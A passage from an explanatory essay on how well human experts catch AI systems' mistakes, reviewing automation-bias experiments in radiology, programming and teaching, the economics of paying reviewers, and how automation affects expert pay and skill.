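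A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent without the prompts and only 39 percent with them. The readers were qualified and could find most of these cancers unaided, so lack of skill was not the main problem. The experiment was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors.

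People may not defer to machines any more than to other advisers. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Relevant training gave much stronger protection against a machine's mistakes in a simulation with 20 residents, or doctors training to be radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a period dedicated to breast imaging. Each resident read written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Every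 case had one version with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version.

The junior residents chose correctly in 77 percent of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45 percent when it was wrong. The senior residents chose correctly in 91 and 89 percent, a difference of one answer in 75. The most dangerous errors were low-risk ratings for cancers. The juniors handled 12 of 25 such cases correctly, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was sound.

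The residents' simulation was probably easier, since a fourth-year resident is unlikely to be harder to mislead than a radiologist with 15 years' experience. The residents worked from text that stated what the scan showed, so they did not have to find anything in an image. The AI's errors were large, and about half of its estimates were wrong, which must have made attentive readers suspicious. The senior residents had both more years of training and more experience with breast imaging, so we can't tell which helped.

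*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do.

### Skill at the task or familiarity with the tool

An overseer can be experienced in the work itself or in using the machine, and a recent experiment with programmers measured both. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 people who could program in Python. Each used an AI coding agent to complete six small tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the automatic checks for another, and had a silent defect for the third, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

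The participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds they saw how well their first three solutions had worked, which checkers seldom get to see at work. The study had no group without this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or simply from practice with the tasks.

Programming skill was associated with better oversight. Those who called themselves beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. People who often handed long tasks to an AI agent were not measurably more careful or successful than people who rarely did.

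Neither result is firm. The participants rated their own skill, and only seven called themselves advanced. Those seven faced 14 silent defects in total, so one more success or failure would have moved their success rate by seven percentage points. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, so skill accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in success between people. With 36 participants, the experiment would miss a true correlation of 0.3 between experience with agents and success more than half the time. It therefore rules out a large benefit from familiarity with the tool, but it could have missed a modest one.

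In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They often ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. A programmer who knows where such code tends to fail can choose a test more likely to expose the defect, which is probably part of what the advanced group did better.

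The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. When they fixed the defect, they also typed for a smaller share of the time, which would fit with reading the code and thinking about it. Keystrokes would therefore have been a misleading measure of their diligence.

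Familiarity with AI through formal training did not prevent physicians from being misled in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

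Graders who did not know which group each physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The group with sound recommendations averaged 85 percent and the group with some flawed ones averaged 73 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, the loss on those cases was presumably nearer 28 points. The trial did not include untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so it does not show that the course was useless. Warnings at the moment of decision can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 trained physicians, in which cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

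### Noticing an error and acting on it

Some people doubt a machine's answer and follow it anyway. In the breast-imaging simulation, the junior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimates was four out of five when the estimates were sound and three when they were wrong. The senior residents' confidence fell from five to one. The junior residents had apparently sensed that something was off, yet they chose the wrong treatment in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

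Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, separately measured whether people doubted an AI system's scores and whether they acted on those doubts. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, from one to five on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the alterations.

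The raters disagreed with 44 percent of the 26 planted errors and with 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they could tell correct scores from wrong ones, though far from reliably. Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters disagreed with 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors.

The raters seldom changed their own scores, whatever they thought of the AI's. They revised 21 percent of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent when it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the raters had already given their own scores, and if a score was sound, they were right to keep it when the AI's was a planted error. Their reluctance to revise did more harm when the AI was right and they were wrong.

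One of those cases also shows how narrow expertise can be. The narrator of a video on cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Their teaching experience had prepared them to judge how well a video explains something, but not whether the explanation is correct. Because everyone in the experiment had teaching experience, the results can't show whether untrained people would have caught fewer of the planted errors.

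### When experts turn down good advice

Rejecting a machine's correct answer is also a mistake, and experienced people may be more likely to make it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Everyone judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means the praise was specific and credited effort rather than talent. They did this once without help and four times with advice from an AI system, which explained its advice differently each time. The researchers chose the items so that 80 percent of the advice was right.

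Averaged over the four rounds with advice, the tutors followed 70 percent of the wrong advice and the untrained group followed 80 percent. But the tutors also rejected more of the right advice, 18 percent compared with 11 percent. Out of 100 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong, the tutors caught about six errors and turned down 14 or 15 correct answers, while the untrained group caught about four errors and turned down fewer than nine correct answers. As a result, the tutors got 72 percent right overall, compared with 75 or 76 percent for the untrained group.

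The tutors were no better at telling right advice from wrong. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a detection and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors needed less evidence before they objected. When working without advice, they also did no better than the others (70 percent against 71), so they were not experts at this task despite their training. They may have had a professional's confidence without the skill, but the experiment did not measure confidence.

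Someone who really is better at spotting errors can also end up with a lower score. Let p be the share of the machine's answers that are right, D the checker's detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, the share of correct final answers is

$$\text{score} = p(1 - F) + (1 - p)D$$

Suppose an expert catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 15 percent of correct answers, while a novice catches 20 percent and rejects 4 percent. The expert is better at telling them apart, with a d′ of 1.3 against 0.9. Their scores depend on how good the machine is:

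| Machine's answers that are right | Expert's score | Novice's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 88.4% |
| 98% | 84.5% | 94.5% |

When the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the expert catches four more errors than the novice in every 100 answers but wrongly rejects about ten more correct ones. With so many correct answers, even a fairly low false-alarm rate leads to many wrong rejections, so the novice does well by mostly agreeing with the machine. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found something similar among online participants, who gained from AI suggestions mainly by adopting the right ones and seldom by overriding the wrong ones.

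The expert in this example could fix the problem by demanding stronger evidence before objecting. If the expert kept the same d′ but lowered their false-alarm rate to the novice's 4 percent, they would still catch about 32 percent of errors and would outperform the novice no matter how reliable the machine was. Experts who learned their threshold on an older, less reliable system may need to raise it when the system improves.

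The score also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the expert is the better checker at 90 percent reliability, even without changing the threshold. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the expert's four misses and 13 or 14 false alarms total about 54 units, and the novice's eight misses and three or four false alarms total about 84. A radiologist who orders too many extra scans may do a better job than one who is more accurate overall but misses tumours.

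Another experiment used a real AI system and planted no errors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without the system's predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. The system alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

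The radiologists had not ignored the predictions. When they could see them, the gap between their own estimates and the system's shrank by 18 percent. This helped when the system was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when the system was itself uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources like this:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = d \times \log(\text{own odds}) + b \times \log(\text{AI evidence})$$

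Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both their own reading (d, unrelated to d′) and the AI's (b). The radiologists' estimated d was close to 1 and their b was below 1, so they trusted their own reading about as much as they should and gave the AI too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow, learns that the AI also suspects disease, and treats that as separate evidence is partly counting the same shadow twice.

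Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 3 if considered alone, but it overlaps with what the radiologist already knows, so it should multiply them by only 1.2, to 2.4 to 1. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence but gives it half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies 2 by the square root of 3 and gets about 3.5 to 1. If treatment makes sense only above 3 to 1, the radiologist will wrongly choose to treat, when without the AI they would have correctly decided not to.

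Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its benefit but would not by itself make anyone's decisions worse than having no AI. The harm in their model comes from double-counting evidence that the person and the AI share. An overseer who is merely stubborn is therefore less of a danger than one who treats a matching result from the machine as independent confirmation.

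Experience may not protect against these mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data, which found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how much AI would help them. This is consistent with the mammography results, because benefiting from mostly good advice is a different task from resisting bad advice. But a hospital could not have used length of service to identify the radiologists who would benefit from the system.

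### Rare errors and small groups

Nearly all these experiments used far higher error rates than an overseer would see at work. The advice was wrong in 20 percent of cases in the tutoring experiment, 30 percent in the main part of the mammography experiment and about half in the residents' simulation. The reason is practical, since a participant would have to check 2,500 items to see 50 errors if the machine erred in 2 percent of cases.

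Frequent errors probably keep people alert, so the same people would catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The programming experiment offers weak evidence for this. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not. The drop is still consistent with what AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues in earlier interviews. One said that once the system was clearly doing a good job, they stopped thinking about it.

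Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Dong and colleagues left out errors that the raters could not have verified from the video, and the wrong estimates in the residents' simulation were always far from the truth. Real systems also make subtle errors, some of them in cases that people find hard too. But doctors may take more care over a real patient than over a test case. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to predict a hospital's detection rate from a laboratory result.

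Experienced people resisted wrong advice better in mammography, in the residents' simulation and in programming, and chance is unlikely to have produced all three results. The size of the advantage is less certain, because estimates range from 25 to 45 percentage points and each of the most skilled groups had between five and ten people. Researchers also can't assign people at random to fifteen years of practice. Those who stay in a profession that long, or who call themselves advanced, may differ in other ways that help them notice errors.

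### Which kind of experience helps

The best-supported link is between skill at the underlying task and catching a machine's mistakes. In the programming experiment, which measured this skill separately from experience with AI, more skilled participants were better at oversight. The residents who had worked in breast imaging were hardly misled. Research on expertise would also predict this link.

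There is little evidence that familiarity with AI tools helps people catch a machine's mistakes. Frequent users of coding agents caught no more defects than other programmers. About 60 percent of the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had used AI tools before, and all of them had studied 50 examples of the system's output, but as a group they still combined the system's predictions badly with their own. Knowing which errors a particular system tends to make may still help, but the experiments gave people little chance to learn this.

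Seniority probably helps only as much as it gave someone practice at the specific task. Years of reading mammograms made radiologists less likely to be misled about them, but professional training in tutoring gave no advantage in judging praise. Even the radiologists with more than 15 years' experience gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. A hospital that relies on a senior doctor to catch the machine's errors therefore needs to measure how many that doctor catches.

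## When is an experienced overseer worth the cost?

An overseer who catches most of a machine's errors can still cost more than those errors would have. Whether an experienced overseer is worth the cost depends on how often the machine goes wrong, how much harm an error does, and how many more errors an experienced person catches than a cheaper one would.

### Pricing a review

The net value of checking a batch of work is the harm avoided, minus the cost of false alarms, minus the cost of the reviewer's time:

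$$V = N \times \left[\, rDH - (1 - r)FA - c \,\right]$$

N is the number of items and r is the machine's error rate. D and F are the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates. H is the harm from an error that gets through, A is the cost of a false alarm, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a firm has a reviewer check 1,000 items, of which 2 percent are wrong (all figures here are invented). The reviewer catches 80 percent of the 20 errors. Each of the 16 caught errors would have done $5,000 of harm, so the review avoids $80,000. The reviewer also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 correct items, and at $50 each these 49 false alarms cost $2,450. At $40 per review, the reviewer's time costs $40,000. The firm comes out $37,550 ahead.

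If a better machine gets only 0.5 percent of items wrong, the same review loses about $22,490, because the reviewer still reads 1,000 items but catches only four errors. If each error does $50,000 of harm, the review is worth its cost again, even at this lower error rate.

The table adds a less experienced reviewer who costs $25 per review and raises as many false alarms as the experienced reviewer, but catches only 45 percent of errors, 35 percentage points fewer. That gap is in the middle of the range from the experiments with radiologists, residents and programmers.

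| Error rate | Harm per error | Net value, experienced reviewer | Net value, cheaper reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $37,550 | $17,550 |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | −$22,490 | −$16,240 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $157,510 | $85,010 |

At the 2 percent error rate, the experienced reviewer costs an extra $15,000, and the extra catches are worth $35,000. When errors are rarer and do only $5,000 of harm, the extra catches are worth $8,750, which is less than the extra cost. A firm that employs a reviewer in those conditions only because the law requires one would save money by hiring the less experienced reviewer.

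The formula assumes that the detection rate stays the same when errors become rare, but people probably catch a smaller share of rare errors, so it probably overstates the benefit of review in those cases. It also counts only the harm that matters to whoever does the calculation. If half of the $5,000 falls on customers who are never compensated, the firm's benefit in the first case is $40,000 against costs of $42,450, and the firm drops the review even though the combined benefit to the firm and its customers exceeds the cost. The formula also leaves out the value of having skilled people available when the system is down.

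### Reading fewer cases

A firm can have its experienced reviewer check only some of the items. In the case where reviewing all 1,000 items lost $22,490, suppose software can pick out 200 that contain 70 percent of the errors. Reading only those costs $8,000 and catches 2.8 errors on average instead of four, and the firm gains about $5,510.

Breast screening in Sweden offers real evidence on this. Researchers running the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system. The system scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read only those with the highest scores. One radiologist read the rest. Sánchez gives the results:

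| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers surfacing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, the number of readings per cancer found fell from about 400 to about 175. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that an increase of more than about 18 percent is unlikely.

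The researchers measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), so some of the extra detections may not have helped the women. Because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, the trial can't show how the machine would have done alone. It does show that a screening programme can use much less expert time without finding fewer cancers.

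### The case for leaving the person out

The review formula also assumes that a reviewer's only faults are missed errors and false alarms that do little harm. But a person who can overrule the machine may replace right answers with wrong ones, and in those cases the machine would do better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine (g = −0.23).

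This average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the machine was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
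| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, expertise is worth most to a firm while its experts still outperform the machine, and after that their interference may do harm.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents search the literature and extract the figures, yielding 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The two analyses shared almost no studies, so the pattern isn't limited to older systems.

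Both analyses set a demanding standard because the researchers identify the better party after seeing the scores, whereas a firm often has to guess in advance. Picking the higher of two noisy averages also makes that standard slightly too high. The results varied enormously between experiments, and an average score gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disastrous one.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. Many firms arrange oversight this way, so the result matters, but it provides little evidence about other arrangements. In the 2026 analysis, people and machines did better together when they handled different parts of the task. Other features of those experiments may explain this, although the Swedish screening programme also divided the work and did well.

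In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, diagnosed written cases better alone than physicians did with access to it. The model alone scored 92 percent. Physicians with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer systems have done better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 test on 304 published hospital cases, in which a system that coordinates several AI models diagnosed at least 80 percent correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage, because the cases were unusually difficult and generalists had to solve them without search engines or colleagues.

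Some systems already work without an expert checking each case. Sánchez describes one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87 percent of cases and correctly cleared 91 percent of the patients without the disease, which met the US Food and Drug Administration's targets. For a narrow task with a known error rate, an eye specialist's time may be more useful elsewhere.

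### The rising cost of vigilance

Paying someone to review doesn't guarantee that they look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that careful review becomes more expensive to motivate as machines improve. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* explains that reviewers of a reliable machine spend their effort on output that is almost always right. Bastani and Cachon call the result the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a firm may rationally give up on oversight even where a person and a machine together would produce the best work.

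Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the machine's error rate and q the chance that the reviewer corrects an error. The submitted answer is then right with probability

$$1 - p(1 - q)$$

Reviewers who never look have a q of zero, so their answers are right with probability 1 − p. Looking carefully raises that probability by only p × q. If the firm pays a bonus R for each right answer, and a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth k, then looking is worthwhile only if

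$$R \geq \frac{k}{pq}$$

Suppose the effort is worth $2 and a careful reviewer corrects 80 percent of errors (these figures are also invented). At a 2 percent error rate, the bonus must be at least $125, and the firm pays it on almost every item because almost every item is right. In the earlier example, a review avoided only $80 of harm per item on average. At a 0.5 percent error rate, the minimum bonus rises to $500 and the harm avoided falls to $20.

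Yin and colleagues prove that, with simple bonuses of this kind, the necessary pay rises at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes, such as rewards for a high overall score, may slow the increase, but pay based only on accuracy must still grow without limit as errors disappear.

A firm can encourage careful checking by planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error, a $50 bonus for each correction makes a careful check worthwhile. Reviewers miss some, so the firm pays the bonus on about 4 percent of items, or $2 per item on average, however reliable the machine is. Reviewers must not be able to tell the planted errors from the rest. The firm could instead reward each real error caught, also at an average of $2 per item. But at a 0.5 percent error rate, the reviewer would receive $500 about once in 250 items, and payments that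 infrequent are a poor basis for a salary.

The argument assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that the firm can't see how hard they look. Many radiologists would presumably read carefully without a bonus, but there is evidence that professionals do slacken. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed nearly 8,000 résumés, some with better AI assistance and some with worse. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI. The weaker system apparently kept them alert.

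Firms can also make careful review cheaper. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing which tasks the machine handles reliably as a separate skill from finding or fixing errors. A radiologist who knows which diseases the system reads well can leave those to it and concentrate on the others. This works best if the machine is predictably weak at certain tasks, so firms may prefer such a machine to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

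### Different errors and unfamiliar cases

A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its results if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than groups of only people or only models, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out.

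In an invented example, a machine answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, they agree on the right answer in 72 and on the wrong answer in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the machine is right in 18 of those. If a second doctor decides the disputed cases and is right in 80 percent of them, the total is about 93 right answers, compared with 90 from always siding with the machine and 80 from always siding with the first doctor.

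The gain depends on the second doctor being right in more than 69 percent of the disputed cases, and those cases may be harder than average. It also depends on the first doctor answering before seeing the machine's answer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first meta-analysis, notes that statistically combining independent judgments reliably gives better results than either source alone. The usual arrangement, in which the person sees the machine's answer first, does so much less reliably. A firm may therefore get more from an experienced person's separate opinion than from their review of the machine's answer, though it has to pay for a full reading of each case.

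Experts are also worth keeping for unfamiliar cases, where a machine may do worse than its record on ordinary cases suggests. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it rated the first as higher risk only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor can notice when a prediction doesn't fit her patient, but detecting a general decline in accuracy requires measurement.

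*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists unfamiliar problems among the areas where people keep an advantage, but its examples come from 2023 to 2025, and it notes that the advantage has been shrinking. It also concludes that benchmark results overstate how well AI systems do in real use. In TheAgentCompany, a 2024 test that simulates work at a software company, the best AI agents completed about 30 percent of 175 tasks on their own. In another test, RE-Bench, the best agents scored roughly four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32.

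An experienced colleague might notice some of the weaknesses that AI models have shown in tests. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a simple business over a long period, every model had runs in which it fell into a failure loop and never recovered. Language models also tended to express 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right, which is a reason to be cautious about having a model review its own work. These tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time has been doubling about every seven months, so current systems would probably do much better. But a firm can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether it can do without its experts, because a model may have memorised some of the answers in training.

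### Severe harm and accountability

In many jobs, most errors do little harm but a few are catastrophic. If one error in 1,000 does $5 million of harm, it adds $5,000 to the average harm per error, which would double the figure in the first example. At a 0.5 percent error rate, the experienced reviewer's loss of $22,490 would shrink to about $2,490. A firm that estimates harm from an ordinary year will miss this added harm, because most years have no catastrophe.

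The higher average justifies review only if reviewers catch catastrophic errors as often as ordinary ones. They may catch them more often if such errors look alarming, or less often if nobody has seen one before.

People also want someone to be accountable for a decision, especially one that injures a patient or sends a person to prison. But naming a responsible person does not by itself prevent harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models whether the law should hold the developer or the operator of an AI system liable when the system invents facts. It finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if doing so leads them to monitor the system. In the earlier example, a firm that bore only half the harm had no reason to pay for review. Under full liability, the same review would gain the firm $37,550.

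People may also put more effort into gathering information when the decision is theirs, as in a model by the economist Susan Athey described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*. It can therefore make sense to leave a person in charge even if the machine would decide better, and improving the machine can hurt the firm if people then try less. This fits the recruiters' behaviour, but it would be a poor argument for keeping a person in charge once their effort no longer improves the result.

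### Cheaper prediction

Economists have also asked which parts of an expert's skill keep their value when machines improve. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate prediction from judgment. Prediction supplies missing information, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and recent AI has made it cheaper. Judgment, which they define more narrowly than psychologists do, is working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A fire commander's sense of what a fire will do next would count as prediction, and his view of how much danger a rescue justifies as judgment.

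Much of what people learn from experience is therefore prediction, and a machine that predicts better makes that part less valuable. It may make judgment, in the economists' sense, more or less valuable, depending on the decision.

Machine prediction can make human judgment more valuable by creating choices that didn't exist before. Suppose a drug helps half of patients and seriously harms the others, and nobody can tell them apart. Doctors won't prescribe it, so they never need to ask whether a patient would accept its side effects in return for the benefit. Once a machine can predict who will benefit, doctors need to ask that question for half the patients.

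Some kinds of judgment matter only because prediction is poor. A traveller who can't predict the traffic has to weigh an hour's wait at the airport against the chance of missing her flight. With a reliable forecast, she can leave just in time, and how much she dislikes waiting hardly matters. Better forecasts may similarly reduce the value of an expert whose skill is choosing safety margins.

Case-by-case judgment is also worth less when someone can write it down in advance. A card company can decide once how many honest purchases it is willing to block to stop one fraud, and software can then apply that rule to millions of transactions. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish such cases, where automating prediction automates the whole decision, from those where better prediction helps a person decide.

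A person who knows what a client wants is hard to replace. A lawyer may know that her client would rather keep a supplier than win every clause in a contract, so a legally sound draft from an AI system could still be wrong for him. Long experience helps her ask about such preferences, since clients don't always know what they will regret. But a junior colleague who has spoken to the client may know his wishes better than a senior one who hasn't, and the client can also tell the AI system directly.

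### How automation changes a job and its pay

An expert's job usually includes tasks that don't need an expert. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume each worker must be able to do all of them. Pay rises when a machine takes over the easy tasks, because the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. If the machine takes over the hard tasks instead, more people can do the job and pay falls.

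They illustrate this with two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the changes:

| | What computers took over | What remained | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | Problem-solving and difficult reconciliations | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | Counting and stocking | −13% | +175% |

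Across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that wages rose and employment fell where the remaining tasks required more expertise, and the reverse where they required less. They roughly estimated the expertise in a task from how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs, which is that more productive clerks met all the demand for their work.

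AI could raise or lower the skill an overseer's job seems to require, depending on which tasks it takes over. If it writes the routine reports and leaves a radiologist the difficult scans, her work becomes more expert. If it reads the difficult scans too and leaves her to approve the results, a firm may conclude that it can hire someone cheaper. That would be a mistake if approving the results safely takes as much skill as reading the scans, but the firm might not find out until an error got through.

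In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026), Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared experienced and entry-level wages in 205 American occupations. Experienced workers earned 40 percent more in the median occupation. The difference was below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and above 100 percent for lawyers, insurance underwriters and credit analysts.

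He then examined how wage growth since late 2022 varied with an occupation's exposure to AI. In occupations where experience earned no extra pay, a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Where experience earned the median premium of 40 percent, wage growth barely varied with exposure. In occupations with premiums near the top of the range, greater exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis concludes that AI replaces textbook knowledge but complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

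The pattern fits that explanation, but the effects are small, and average wages can rise without anyone getting a raise. Employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, though Davis's colleague Tyler Atkinson cautions that AI may not be the cause. Suppose an occupation has 70 experienced workers earning $100,000 and 30 beginners earning $50,000. If ten beginners leave and employers do not replace them, the average wage rises by almost 5 percent. If the experienced workers earned only $55,000, it would rise by less than 1 percent. A fall in junior hiring could therefore produce some of the pattern Davis found, even if employers valued experience no more than before.

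## How much skill do experts lose when machines do the routine work?

The comparison of the two reviewers assumed that the experienced one keeps catching 80 percent of errors. If years of light checking lowered that to 60 percent, the firm's gain from each batch would fall from $37,550 to $17,550, the same as with the cheaper reviewer. Whether this happens depends on how fast unused skills fade and whether watching a machine do a job counts as using the skill.

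### Forgetting through disuse

Psychologists have usually studied forgetting by training people on a task, testing them straight away, and testing them again after a period without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results of this kind from about 8,700 people. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, much like Hedges' g:

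| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The losses don't rise steadily with time because the experiments at each interval used different tasks, not because people forget more in two weeks than in two months. The table shows that a large loss is common within days of training, but it doesn't reliably show how much more people lose later. The figure for more than a year comes from only three results.

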